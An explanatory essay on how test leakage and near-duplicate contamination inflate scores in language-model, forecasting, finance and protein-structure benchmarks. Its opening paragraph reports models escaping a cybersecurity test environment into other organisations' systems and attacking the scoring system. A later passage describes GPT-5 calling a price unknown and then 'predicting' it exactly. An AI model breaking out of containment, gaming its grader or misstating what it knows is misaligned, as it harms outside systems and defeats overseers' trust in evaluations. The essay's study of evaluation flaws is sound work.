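Isolation can also fail. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark broke out of their test environment and into other organisations' systems. OpenAI first reported that the models had reached an answer key, but an independent investigation concluded that they were attacking the scoring system. OpenAI had deliberately relaxed the models' safety settings, so the incident is weak evidence of how often this would happen in ordinary tests.

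Finance has no close counterpart. A programmer may accidentally give a trading rule tomorrow's prices, but the rule can't go looking for them.

### Searching as of a past date

In an as-of test, the experimenter usually wants the model to read the news available on a chosen date, so they limit a search engine to older pages. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested this method in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*. They took 393 forecasting questions with known outcomes, set the date limit to the day each question opened, and collected about 100 pages per question from Google. A language model then judged whether each page contained later information. For 71% of the questions, at least one page strongly pointed to the answer, and for 41%, at least one page directly revealed it. DuckDuckGo did worse, at 81% and 55%.

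Some pages kept their original date through years of updates. A missile database dated 2017, for example, listed launches up to 2023. Others were old articles with new headlines beside them, and some displayed the wrong date. Missing news can also reveal an answer. If a timeline of conflict between America and Iran runs to 2025 and mentions no war, a model asked whether there would be one by 2024 can tell that there wasn't.

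El Lahib and colleagues then measured how leaked pages affected forecasts, using 93 questions for which Google had returned a page with the answer. Without any pages, the model's Brier score was 0.244, hardly better than the 0.25 it would get by always answering 50%. Its score was 0.242 with pages that contained no later information, and 0.108 with pages that had strong or direct leaks. So almost all of the apparent benefit of searching came from leakage. The effect would be smaller on an ordinary set of questions, because the researchers had picked questions with a leak.

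Even a search that returns only old pages can hint at later events through the order of its results. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a date limit of December 2018 and got prominent results about the city's virology institute, which few people outside China had heard of before the pandemic. The search engine had ranked old pages using present-day information about what became important.

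Experimenters can reduce these leaks. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a system that filters search results by date and uses a language model to check them for leaks. It also limits the dates of the data that other tools can return and blocks websites that announce outcomes. But removing leaky pages can also bias the test. If an article pointed to the wrong outcome and its publisher later corrected it, the filter removes it, so the model never sees evidence that would have misled a forecaster at the time. It is safer to save copies of web pages as events unfold and search only those copies, using a search method that doesn't rely on later knowledge.

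Revised financial data cause the same problem as the updated web page. In 2002, the American energy company Enron drastically changed its reported earnings for 1998 to 2001, and many databases no longer hold the original figures. A strategy tested on the corrected figures could avoid Enron's shares in 2000 because of information that no investor had then. The usual remedy is to record what each source reported at the time. Qian and colleagues did this by using the first published value of each economic statistic.

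### Questions that give away their own answers

A question's presence in a test can reveal its answer, even if the model has no memory of the event and no search tool. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She died in 2022, so a researcher in 2025 may include the question in a test. A model that knows the test takes place in 2025 can work out that the answer is no, because a yes could not have been confirmed until 2026, when she would have turned 100.

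The effect on scores can be large. For example, a test might contain 100 questions from 2023 of the form "Will this happen before 2036?", where each event has a 40% chance of happening by then and a 10% chance of happening within the first year.

1. After a year, about ten of the events have happened, and those questions have resolved as yes. The other 90 remain open, since nothing can settle them as no before 2036.
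2. A researcher who collects resolved questions gets only the ten, and the answer to all of them is yes.
3. A forecaster who correctly gives each event a 40% chance has a Brier score of (0.4 − 1)², or 0.36. One who always answers 100% has a perfect score of 0.
4. In 2036, all 100 questions can count. The first forecaster's expected score is 0.4 × 0.36 + 0.6 × 0.16, or 0.24, and the second's is 0.60.

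The early test therefore ranks the two forecasters in the wrong order. Paleka and colleagues found that questions of this kind made up at least 3.8% of a published dataset by Halawi and colleagues and at least 10% of another. The Halawi dataset included a question about whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. The remedy is to use only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test.

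Questions written from news reports after the event are often easier to guess. One dataset includes a question about whether somebody would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024, which nobody would ask unless it had happened. Paleka and colleagues trained a small 2021 language model on earlier questions from this dataset and gave it no news to read. It answered up to 80% of the four-option questions correctly, compared with 25% for random guessing.

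Investors know a version of this problem as survivorship bias. Suppose 20 of 100 companies lose all their value in bankruptcy and the other 80 gain 50%. The average return is 20%, but a database of only the survivors shows 50%. News-based questions omit failures in a similar way. A company that closes in early 2025 soon drops out of the news, so a program that writes questions from news reports is unlikely to ask about its revenue later that year, even though the question would have been reasonable in 2024 and the right answer was zero.

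### Does it help to tell a model to ignore later events?

Instructions of this kind can be very firm. One prompt in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) includes the line "you must assume you never learned it". In experiments with GPT-4o and nine other models, however, such instructions removed only part of the advantage. Li and colleagues found that the instruction closed 91% of the gap between older and newer questions in business but only 33% in politics, perhaps because heavily reported events are harder to suppress.

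Qian and colleagues found that the instruction mainly changed how models described their answers. Without a date, GPT-5 described the outcome as already known for 39% of the facts. When the prompt set the date to the end of the month before, that share fell to 1%, but accuracy only fell from 76% to 75%. GPT-5 described Intel's closing share price for January 2021 as unknown, then correctly "predicted" $55.51. The instruction may have had less effect here than in Li and colleagues' experiment because GPT-5 had to choose one value, whereas a model that gives a probability can move it towards 50%.

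Discarding the questions a model says it knows doesn't work either. When GPT-5 said it didn't know a fact, it was still right 75% of the time for facts from before its knowledge cutoff, compared with 33% for facts from after it.

A more reliable method is to train a model only on text from before the chosen date, as He, Lv and colleagues (2025) did in *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*. *DatedGPT* (2026) used such models to measure how much later knowledge improved a backtest that traded on news headlines. With one family of models, the Sharpe ratio was 3.20 when each version was trained only on text from years before the headlines it was used for, and 3.65 when a single later version was used for all the headlines. With another family, the ratio rose from 0.86 to 1.46. Models of this kind are still small, however, and the ones that Qian and colleagues tested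 scored close to chance on facts from both before and after their cutoffs.

### Tracing leaks through a model's reasons

An experimenter can look for leakage in the reasons a model gives, instead of trying to prevent it. In *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, Zhang, Chen and Stadie use a language model to split those reasons into individual factual claims. The method then works out when each claim first became public, searching the web if necessary, and marks the claim as leaked if that was after the as-of date.

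Some leaked claims matter more than others, so the method weights each by its effect on the forecast. It reruns the model with different subsets of the claims and calculates each claim's Shapley value, which is its average contribution over all the orders in which the claims could be added. Suppose there are two claims. Claim A alone improves the forecast by 0.2, claim B alone by 0.4, and both together by 0.5. A adds 0.2 if it comes first and 0.1 if it comes second, so its value is 0.15. B adds 0.4 if it comes first and 0.3 if it comes second, so its value is 0.35. If only B leaked, the leakage rate is 0.35/0.5, or 70%.

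One of the real questions, posed as of September 1, 2018, was whether Elon Musk would face sanctions for a tweet about buying out Tesla. The model, Qwen3.5-35B, made seven claims. Three described events in August, such as the tweet. Three concerned a settlement with the American financial regulator. The model dated the settlement to late August, but a search showed that it happened on September 29. The last claim mentioned a $20 million fine, which answers the question. The weighted leakage rate was 46%.

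The researchers tested three models on 1,942 questions that had resolved before every model's cutoff. When the models had only an instruction about the date, between 1.0% and 5.2% of the weight came from leaked claims. Date-filtered search raised this to between 4.7% and 13.1%. Adding a checker that rejects leaked claims and makes the model answer from the remaining ones reduced leakage to between 0.8% and 1.8%. Accuracy, measured as one minus the Brier score, fell by at most 1.5 percentage points.

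How much leakage inflates a score depends on how predictable the outcome was. For US Supreme Court cases, leaked claims carried a third of the weight when the model could search, but the checker lowered the score only from 0.835 to 0.818. In another task, the model had to rank shares as of December 1, 2019 by their returns over the next six months, which included the start of the pandemic. With search, leaked claims carried 73% of the weight, and the checker lowered the score from 0.724 to 0.613, where 0.5 is chance.

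Zhang, Chen and Stadie treat the 0.613 as what an honest analyst could have achieved before the pandemic. That may be too generous, because the method checks only what the model writes down. A model that remembers the rise of Moderna, the vaccine maker, could use true facts from 2019 to justify ranking it first. Li and colleagues found evidence of such hidden influence. Under a date instruction, almost 99% of the written reasoning from models trained to reason at length contained no later information, yet these models kept a larger advantage on older questions than the other models did. A low leakage rate therefore doesn't show that a backtest is free of contamination, although a high rate is good evidence of it.

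### What a date does establish

*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* also includes 827 ForecastBench questions that resolved after all three models' cutoffs. Without search, the leakage rate was between 0.2% and 0.6%, and the researchers attribute even this to invented claims that happened to have later dates. With date-filtered search, the rate on the same questions was between 16.7% and 18.5%, because the search tool gave the models outcomes that were not in their training data.

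A date after the training cutoff is strong evidence that the model has not seen the answer when three conditions hold. The developer must have fixed the weights before anyone wrote the item or, for a forecast, before the outcome was known. The tools must return nothing newer than the as-of date, and the choice of questions must not depend on how they turned out. The model then cannot have memorized that item's answer, although it may have learned to solve the item from a very similar older one.

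## How do near-duplicates get past a time split?

A test item's content can be much older than its publication date. People who write mathematics contests, programming exercises and exams often reuse ideas, so a problem published last month may closely resemble one that has been online for ten years. A split by date puts the new problem in the test set and leaves the old one in the training data.

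### Kinds of near-duplicate

One problem in the 2025 AIME asks for the sum of all bases *b* above 9 in which the number written as 17 divides the number written as 97. In base *b*, these numbers are *b* + 7 and 9*b* + 7. The website Quora has a paraphrase of this problem, which asks about the bases in which *b* + 7 divides 9*b* + 7. A model that has learned the answer to the Quora question (21 and 49, if the base must be above 9) only has to add those two numbers to solve the AIME problem.

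A semantic duplicate is a training example that is worded differently from the test item, but learning to solve it is enough to solve the item. Another 2025 AIME problem is to find the sum of the positive integers *n* for which *n* + 2 divides 3(*n* + 3)(*n*² + 9). Replacing *n* with −2 changes the product only by a multiple of *n* + 2 and gives 39, so *n* + 2 must divide 39, and *n* is 1, 11 or 37. A question on Mathematics Stack Exchange is to find when *n* + 3 divides *n*² + 27. The same trick works with −3, which gives 36. The two problems have different answers, but anyone who understands the solution to one can quickly solve the other.

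Items can also share a template. MuSR, a benchmark of long reasoning puzzles, has 250 murder mysteries that a program built from the same kind of plan, with two suspects and facts about means, motive and opportunity. Solving one mystery doesn't reveal the murderer in the next, but practice on some of them may help with the rest. Angulo and colleagues treat this as a separate type of contamination because new questions don't remove it if they follow the old template.

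Two items can be related through a shared event instead of a shared method. Share prices fell around the world in early 2020 because of the pandemic, so a model trained on German prices from those months has learned something about American prices in the same months.

A newly published item is unlikely to have an exact copy in older training data, unless its author reused an old problem. A time split protects much less against paraphrases, semantic duplicates and shared templates.

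### Older relatives of the 2025 AIME problems

Balunovic and colleagues used Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that searches the web, to look for earlier versions of the 2025 AIME problems. They list similar pages for eight of the 30 problems, including the two described above, and for one of the 30 problems from HMMT, a less prominent contest.

These older pages could raise a model's AIME score by at most 8/30, or 26.7 percentage points. That would happen only if the model solved all eight problems because of the pages and would have failed all eight without them.

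For a strong model, the effect must be far smaller. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 95.0% on average over four attempts, or 28.5 of 30 problems. Even if it solved all eight problems every time, it must have averaged at least 20.5 of the other 22, or 93%. A model that does so well on the other problems would probably have solved most of the eight without help. Balunovic and colleagues describe the eight as mostly easier problems that do not affect the overall results. Each of the two AIME papers has 15 problems, which usually get harder as the paper goes on, and none of the eight is among the last five of either paper.

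The same reasoning doesn't offer this reassurance for a weak model. A DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters solved six problems (20%), all of which could be among the eight.

Nobody outside the companies can calculate the effect. It depends on whether each page was in a model's training data, whether the model learned anything from it, and whether the model would have solved the problem anyway. Comparing a model's accuracy on the eight problems with its accuracy on the other 22 doesn't measure the effect, because the eight are easier. The uncertainty matters most for close rankings. GPT-5 led the next model, GLM 4.5, by 1.7 points, which is half a problem. If GPT-5 had solved one problem only because of an older page, the order of the two models would be wrong.

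### A search through Olmo 3's training data

A web search is a poor substitute for a search of the training data. The developers of the language model Olmo 3 publish its training data, so Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) could search it for near-duplicates of benchmark items (*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*). They used four benchmarks, which were MBPP (short Python exercises for beginners), CodeForces (programming contest problems), MuSR's murder mysteries, and ZebraLogic (1,000 logic puzzles).

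The search covered a random 1% of the pretraining data and all of the post-training data.

1. An embedding model converted each text into a long list of numbers, such that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.
2. For each MBPP and CodeForces item, the researchers took the most similar 0.1% of texts from each of five training datasets. From these they selected either the closest 100 or a random 100.
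3. Google's Gemini 3 Flash judged whether each selected text was a semantic duplicate of the item. The more capable Gemini 3 Pro then checked the pairs that Flash had flagged.

All the MBPP exercises and 75.9% of the CodeForces problems had at least one semantic duplicate. For example, one MBPP exercise asks for a function that flattens a nested list (a list that contains other lists), and the training data included a function that does this by a different method. Easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have a duplicate, which fits the pattern in the AIME. The researchers found no duplicates for MuSR, but they found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic test set in the data for the last stage of training. The Olmo team has since fixed this error.

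Spiesberger and colleagues consider their figures lower bounds because they searched only a sample of the pretraining data and the judge missed some duplicates. When they checked the judge against 190 pairs they had labelled by hand, it missed 30% of the CodeForces pairs in which the test problem was a special case of the training problem.

But the judge also made errors in the other direction, wrongly flagging up to 5.5% of the pairs that were not duplicates. These errors add up because an item counts as duplicated if any one of hundreds of candidates is flagged. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of unrelated texts, a set of 100 will contain at least one false match 63% of the time. The second check was meant to remove these false matches. A stricter measure avoids most of the problem by counting only the single most similar text, which was a semantic duplicate for about 90% of the MBPP items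 but only 28% of the CodeForces problems. The MBPP result is therefore solid, but the 76% for CodeForces is less certain. The judges also applied a looser standard to CodeForces, where an older problem could count as a duplicate if it supplied the main insight for the test problem.

### Why filters miss them

Developers usually try to remove test items from training data by looking for matching text. OpenAI's filter for GPT-3 looked for 13 words in a row that also appeared in a test item, and its filter for GPT-4 looked for matching strings of 50 characters. Neither filter can detect a problem retold with a different story or a function written another way.

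Spiesberger and colleagues applied several of these filters to the duplicates they had found. The best single filter removed 6.5% of the CodeForces pairs. All the filters together removed 10.9% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.6% of the MBPP pairs. They would probably remove more from raw data, because the Olmo team had already filtered its data and may have removed the most obvious copies. Still, a developer who has run a text filter cannot conclude that the remaining data contain no near-duplicates of the test items.

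### Does training on relatives raise scores?

How much widespread duplicates matter depends on how much models gain from them. To measure the gain, Spiesberger and colleagues split each of three benchmarks in half, trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half, and tested it on both halves.

On MuSR, training on duplicates raised accuracy on the half without duplicates from 66% to between 86% and 88%, with about the same effect from exact copies and rewritten mysteries. When the researchers instead trained the model on the non-duplicate texts in its own corpus that were most similar to MuSR, accuracy stayed between 65% and 69%, so practice on the same general topic was not enough to produce the gain.

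Results on the other benchmarks were mixed. On MBPP, exact copies raised accuracy by 17 points on the exercises they duplicated but only 2 points on the rest, while rewritten solutions raised it by 9 and 7 points, respectively. On ZebraLogic, exact copies raised accuracy on both halves of the benchmark, but rewritten puzzles hardly helped, and one combination of changes lowered accuracy by more than 8 points.

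The researchers call a gain shallow if it extends to other items in the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks. After training on mysteries, Olmo 3 still scored about 28% on True Detective, another set of mystery puzzles. This is weak evidence, because guessing gives about 24%, so the puzzles may be too hard for Olmo 3 to show an improvement. Training on rewritten MBPP solutions raised the score on HumanEval, a related programming benchmark, from 55% to 67%, so in that case the model seems to have become better at programming.

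A further experiment used a more realistic number of duplicates. For a given MBPP item, about 40% of the closest 0.1% of training texts were duplicates, or 4 in every 10,000 training texts (0.4 × 0.001). To match this rate for MuSR, the researchers replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary training examples with four rewrites of each of 125 mysteries. They compared the resulting models with models trained on the ordinary examples alone.

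| Model | Gain on the 125 mysteries with duplicates (points) | Gain on the 125 held-out mysteries (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 16.9 | 11.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 13.2 | 9.9 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 15.3 | 11.4 |

These gains appear after ten passes through the data. After five passes, the two versions of Olmo 3 were indistinguishable on held-out mysteries, and part of the later gap arose because the version without duplicates fell from 57% to 51%. The evidence from the two Qwen models is stronger.

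The "realistic" duplication rate comes from MBPP, whose simple exercises have unusually many near-duplicates, whereas the researchers found none for MuSR in the Olmo data. The result is therefore an estimate of what would happen to a benchmark like MuSR if it were as heavily duplicated as MBPP. The researchers also duplicated 125 mysteries at once, so mysteries made up 5% of the training examples. The effect could be smaller in a leading model's training data, which is much larger and more varied. It could also be larger, because developers now deliberately generate rewritten versions of useful examples.

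### From old benchmarks to new ones

Spiesberger and colleagues looked for relatives of benchmarks that already existed when the Olmo team collected its data. One of these, MBPP, dates from 2021, about four years before Olmo 3. Some of its relatives may descend from the benchmark, because people discuss test problems online and developers generate training exercises modelled on them. A problem published after the cutoff cannot have descendants in the training data, only relatives that somebody wrote independently or that its author drew on. The figures of 76% and 100% are therefore not estimates for a post-cutoff test set.

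The number of near-duplicates a new item has probably depends on the type of item. There are only so many short Python exercises for beginners, so a new set would already have many near-duplicates when it came out. Organisers of major mathematics contests check that their problems are original, and Balunovic and colleagues found matches for nine of the 60 problems in the two contests. They searched the open web for similar pages, so they may have missed near-duplicates that a search of the training data would find.

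The training experiments apply more directly to new test sets. The held-out mysteries had no duplicates in the training data, yet accuracy on them rose because the model had trained on others from the same series. Similarly, training on twenty years of AIME problems may raise a model's score on this year's AIME, even if every new problem is original. Contests with an established style are especially prone to this effect. A model also tends to get problems with a shared template all right or all wrong, so they provide less information than the same number of unrelated problems.

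### Purging and embargo

Finance researchers have long known that data on either side of a split date can overlap. In 2017 Marcos López de Prado, who worked with Bailey on backtest overfitting, developed a method that removes the overlap by dropping some of the training data.

Suppose a researcher has 1,000 days of prices and wants to predict, on each day, the return over the next 20 days. The researcher tests the strategy on days 401 to 500 and trains it on the other 900. The return for day 390 runs until day 410, so a training example from before the test period contains prices from inside it. Purging drops every training day whose 20-day return overlaps a test day's return. Those are days 381 to 400 and, because the last test return runs until day 520, days 501 to 520. An embargo then drops a few more days, such as 521 to 530, because prices just after the test period still reflect what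 happened during it. This leaves 850 training days.

A similar precaution would have helped in testing the models that *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2025) examines. These models train on thousands of series of numbers, such as electricity use and share prices, and then forecast series they have never seen. Testers often withhold a whole series from training but leave in other series from the same period. The model can then learn about an event from one of those series and use that knowledge to "forecast" the withheld one.

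To measure this, Meyer and colleagues trained a small model on two nearly identical datasets and asked it to forecast the American S&P 500 index in 2020. Neither dataset included the S&P 500. One included seven other stock indices up to December 2019, and the other included them up to December 2020. Over the period to the start of May, during which markets crashed and began to recover, the average error was about 217 with the first dataset and 190 with the second. After that, the two versions of the model did equally well. The version trained on the later data did better in eight of ten runs, which would happen about 5% of the time if neither had an advantage, so the result is suggestive but not conclusive. The seven indices were only a small part of the data, which contained 484 series.

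The effect can be much larger when the series are closely related. Meyer and colleagues cite an experiment by Rodrigo and Ortiz, who forecast passenger numbers on the Madrid metro without training on any metro data. The error fell by 43% when the training data included bus, road and train traffic from the test period.

A strict date solves this problem. Meyer and colleagues recommend that all the test data should be newer than the latest training cutoff, the same rule that applies to comparisons of language models. The model may still use what it knows about an event that began before that date, such as an ongoing war, as any forecaster would.

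Filtering by date does not remove semantic duplicates. A new mathematics problem may closely resemble one that has been online for years, so no practical gap between the training cutoff and the test period would exclude the overlap. Testers need to compare the content of test items with older material and remove the close matches. A finance researcher can remove the overlapping training examples and retrain the strategy, but someone testing a finished language model can only remove test items.

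After searching for older near-duplicates of the test items, a tester can either remove the items that have them and report a single score on the rest, or keep all the items and report a separate score for each level of similarity. Separate scores are more informative because they show whether the model's success depends on having seen something similar.

### A date split sorted by similarity

Structural biologists have tried the second option. Many drugs work by fitting into a pocket on the surface of a protein. The drug molecule is called a ligand, and its position in the pocket is its pose. Cofolding models such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 predict the shape of the protein and the pose of the ligand together. They are trained on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of experimentally determined structures.

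In *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called Runs N' Poses from 2,600 structures released after September 30, 2021, the training cutoff of all four models they compared. Going by release date alone, none of these structures should be in the models' training data.

They then compared each ligand with the training data. Their similarity score multiplies the share of the protein's pocket that also appears in a training structure by how much the two ligands' poses overlap in shape and chemical features. If the pocket matches by 90% and the poses by 80%, the score is 72 out of 100. They counted a prediction as a success if the ligand was within 2 ångströms of its true position (an ångström is about the size of a small atom) and its distances from the surrounding protein were accurate.

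For all four models, the success rate rose with similarity to the training data. *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* (2026) reports that AlphaFold 3 succeeded on 29% of 90 ligands in the lowest similarity band, from 0 to 20. Low-similarity ligands have little effect on an overall score because 75% of the ligands in Runs N' Poses have a similarity above 50. The share is 87% in PoseBusters, an older benchmark.

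The mix can change a score even if the model stays the same. Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of ligands with a similarity above 50 and on 40% of the others. Its overall score would be 70% with the mix in Runs N' Poses and 75% with the mix in PoseBusters. A chemist with an entirely new type of molecule should expect 40%, but couldn't learn that from either overall score.

The lower success rate at low similarity is not explained by unusual ligands being inherently harder to fit into a known pocket. Škrinjar and colleagues gave a conventional physics-based docking program the correct shape of each protein, and it did about equally well at every level of similarity. The test does not rule out that the pockets themselves are harder to predict.

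In another test, the researchers found the most similar training structure for each ligand and placed the new ligand where the old one had been. Judged by position alone, this came close to AlphaFold 3 for ligands that were highly similar to those in the training structures. The method isn't usable in practice because finding the best match required the true structure, but it shows that a model could get much of its score on these ligands by copying.

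Boltz-2, a later model, was trained on structures up to June 2023, which added more than 25,000 entries. The extra data moved more of the test ligands into the high-similarity bands but did not noticeably improve the success rate at a given level of similarity. A model with a later cutoff can therefore score higher overall because its training data contains more structures similar to the test items.

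Close relatives in the training data can also change which model looks best. According to *Molecular docking versus co-folding for protein–peptide pose prediction*, Boltz-2 was the most accurate of three cofolding models on a set of structures that overlapped with its training data. On structures without close relatives, all three did much worse and Boltz-2 fell slightly behind the others.

Models do not always fail on test cases that differ from their training data. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* tested three models on ligands that bind to one protein of the virus that causes COVID-19, using structures determined after the models' cutoffs. Each model placed more than half of the ligands within 2 ångströms of their experimentally determined positions, and the models could do this for ligands unlike those in their training data.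 Since all the ligands bind to the same protein, the result may not hold for proteins in general.

Sorting by similarity leaves the fewest items in the bands that matter most. Polaris' version of the *Runs N' Poses* test set lists 76 structures in the lowest-similarity band and 477 in the highest. With 90 ligands and a success rate of 29%, the standard error is about 5 points. One improvement in *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations*, from 21% to 26% in the lowest band, amounts to four more ligands.

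The result also depends on the measure of similarity. Earlier studies treated a structure as new if its protein shared less than 40% of its sequence with any training protein. Škrinjar and colleagues found many pairs of proteins that passed this test even though they had the same pocket and held the ligand in the same way.

A time split also depends on which date it uses. *BioEmu2* (2026) reports results on Runs N' Poses after removing 584 structures deposited in the archive by the cutoff but released later. A training set chosen by deposit date could have included them.

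Biologists have two advantages over people who test language models. Their training data come from a public archive, and they can measure how closely two molecules overlap. Someone testing a language model on mathematics problems usually has to search the web instead of the training data, and ask a person or a language model to judge how similar two problems are. A benchmark maker could still publish two scores, one for the items with a known close match and one for the rest.

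### Testing for relatives when the data are private

If nobody can search the training data, a tester can change the questions and compare scores. Angulo and colleagues recommend choosing in advance changes such as new names, different numbers or an irrelevant extra sentence, and reporting the scores on both the original and the changed questions. A larger drop than expected by chance suggests that the model relied on the questions' familiar form.

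Rewriting the questions can detect a memorised answer, but it is less useful against semantic duplicates. A model that learned the divisibility trick from an old forum question can apply it to any numbers, so its score would not drop. Rewriting can also hide a drop in scores after the cutoff that would have appeared on the original questions.

Song, Yan and colleagues (2026) took a less direct approach in *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*. They had language models delete parts of a question, reword it and add noise, then gave several of these damaged versions together to another copy of the model. Models sometimes did better with the damaged versions than with one full version. Song and colleagues suggest that the fragments helped the models recall the test. But seeing the same question presented in several ways might help a model even without contamination. The experiment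 used only 100 questions, so the results are weak evidence.

### Is it wrong to reuse a known method?

On one view, training on older problems similar to those in the test is a legitimate way for a model to learn, and it would be strange to subtract the effect from its score. A student who recognises a type of problem from past exams and applies the right method has learned what the course was meant to teach.

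Spiesberger and colleagues accept much of this. They note that some developers now aim to cover all common tasks in training, and that a model could be useful even if most of its generalization were shallow. But they argue that developers should then say so, because a test set that resembles the training data cannot show how a model would do on unfamiliar tasks. Angulo and colleagues similarly argue that earlier exposure counts as contamination only if it lets a model reach its score without using the ability the score is supposed to measure.

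How much a near-duplicate weakens a test result therefore depends on what the result is meant to show. If a model has memorised the answer to a paraphrase, as with the Quora question, its success on that item is no evidence that it can solve anything. If it has learned the method from a semantic duplicate, its success is evidence that it can apply the method to a new case, but not that it could have found the method by itself.

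A claim that a model solves 80% of contest problems can also hold despite near-duplicates, if future problems closely resemble older ones about as often as the test problems do. That is a reasonable assumption for next year's AIME, but not for a chemist who wants to design a drug unlike any in the archive, because the ligands relevant to that work are in the lowest similarity bands.

Comparisons between models are more fragile because two models may have seen different relatives of the test items. Comparing training methods that start from the same model is safer, but it fails if one method adds data that contain such relatives. In the MuSR experiment, models whose training data differed in only 500 of 10,000 examples ended up 10 to 11 points apart on mysteries that neither had seen, which shows how large the error could be.

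## Does a drop in scores after the cutoff measure leakage?

A drop in scores after the cutoff can indicate leakage, but its size doesn't measure the leakage. Scores also fall when a model's knowledge is out of date or when later questions are harder. And a model can have trained on the source of a question without its scores dropping after the cutoff. To measure leakage, a researcher needs information from outside the test, such as an exact cutoff date or a second model that cannot have seen the answers.

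### The before-and-after check

A tester compares a model's average score on items dated before its training cutoff with its average on later items, and treats a higher score on the older items as a sign of contamination. Jain and colleagues did this with LiveCodeBench in 2024. GPT-4o did considerably worse on LeetCode problems dated November 2023 or later, just after its cutoff, and an early DeepSeek model did worse on those from September 2023 onward. They concluded that both models had probably trained on the older problems.

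Benchmark makers still use the check, often to argue that their benchmark is uncontaminated. *ORQA* (2026), a test of professional knowledge, reports that 14 of 15 models did at least as well on items from after their cutoffs, and concludes that contamination is unlikely to explain the scores. But GPT-5.4's score of 77.8% on post-cutoff items came from only three items. *LongSocialBench* (2026) found that models did no better on online discussions from 2008 to 2018 than on discussions from early 2026. However, the older discussions came from Stack Exchange and the newer ones from Hacker News, so the website changed along with the date.

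*FIRE-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can rediscover published findings, grouped its tasks by difficulty before comparing scores from before and after the training cutoff. One agent scored 65 out of 100 on easy tasks from before its cutoff and 42 on later ones, but it did better on the later tasks in the medium and hard groups. The margins of error were as large as 21 points, so these results are compatible with considerable leakage or none.

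A graph can also hide a sudden drop in scores if each point averages over several years. *InteractBench* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026) looked for a sudden drop and found only gradual changes, but each point on its graph is a model's average success on all programming problems from a given year onwards. Suppose a model solves 60% of the problems from each year up to 2023 and 40% of those from 2024 and 2025, with the same number of problems each year. Its average is 53% on problems from 2020 onwards, 52% from 2021, 50% from 2022, 47% from 2023 and 40% from 2024. The 20-point drop between 2023 and 2024 appears as a gradual decline, with no step larger than 7 points.

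### Four false alarms out of five

Zhang and Stadie tried the check on questions whose answers could not have leaked. They gave five leading models (GPT-5, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and MiniMax-M3) only ForecastBench questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's documented cutoff, which left between 332 and 767 questions per model. They split each model's questions at the median date and compared the older half with the newer half.

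They used the Brier score, in which lower is better. To allow for some questions being harder than others, they subtracted the model's Brier score from that of the crowd on the prediction market:

*s* = (*c* − *Y*)² − (*P* − *Y*)²

Here *c* is the crowd's probability, *P* the model's and *Y* the outcome (1 or 0). If the crowd gave an event a 60% chance, the model gave it 80%, and it happened, then *s* is 0.16 − 0.04, or 0.12. A higher *s* is better.

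Four of the five models did significantly better on the older half, by 0.044 to 0.061. An auditor who relied on the check would have wrongly concluded that all four had memorised the outcomes, which had not yet occurred when their training data ended.

Zhang and Stadie attribute the drop to recency, meaning that a model legitimately has better information about times close to its cutoff. A model whose training data end in January 2025 can forecast fairly well who will be governing Germany or what oil will cost in March 2025. Its forecasts for March 2026 are worse because much of its information is out of date by then. This can happen even if the training data include nothing about either month.

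The fifth model, MiniMax-M3, had a gap of only 0.017, which could easily be chance. It had the latest cutoff, so its questions covered only March to July 2026. When Zhang and Stadie limited all five models to those months, the gaps shrank to between 0.001 and 0.017. The size of a gap therefore seems to depend much more on the length of the period the questions cover than on the model. The margins of error were about 0.05, so this comparison supports that explanation but doesn't prove it. A change in the kinds of question asked over the longer periods may also have contributed, but that wouldn't be leakage either.

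### Why more questions don't help

The trouble with the check is that recency and leakage both depend on the distance from the cutoff. Let *m* be a model's measured average Brier score on questions from some period. Let *m*₀ be the score it would have had using only legitimate knowledge, and *L* the improvement from leaked answers. Then

*m* = *m*₀ − *L*

After the cutoff, *L* is zero, so the measured score is not inflated. Before the cutoff, the tester observes only *m*, and an equal increase in *m*₀ can offset any increase in *L*.

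For example, suppose a model's Brier score is 0.15 before the cutoff and 0.20 after it. If the score before the cutoff would also have been 0.15 without leakage, recency explains the whole gap. If it would have been 0.20, leakage explains the whole gap. If the older questions were harder and it would have been 0.23, leakage lowered the score by 0.08, which is more than the gap. Zhang and Stadie prove that without further assumptions, the average leakage could be anything from 0 to 1 − *m*, which here is 0.85. Adding questions makes the estimate of *m* more precise but doesn't narrow this range.

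The upper end of the range is implausible, since every honest forecast would have to be certain and wrong. A more realistic ceiling for the honest score is 0.25, which a forecaster gets by always answering 50%. But this still leaves a range from 0 to 0.10, twice the gap the tester started with.

The same algebra applies when there is no gap. If the measured score is 0.20 both before and after the cutoff, the earlier score without leakage may have been 0.20, or it may have been 0.23, with leakage lowering it by 0.03.

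### Contaminated sources without a drop

A second study, *Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2026), found that the drop can disappear depending on how the questions are written. The researchers started with 20,277 mathematics and physics papers posted online between May 2023 and June 2025. They used OpenAI's o4-mini to turn results from 1,098 of these papers into 1,643 questions that each take several steps of reasoning. They tested eight models from four developers, with training cutoffs between October 2023 and January 2025.

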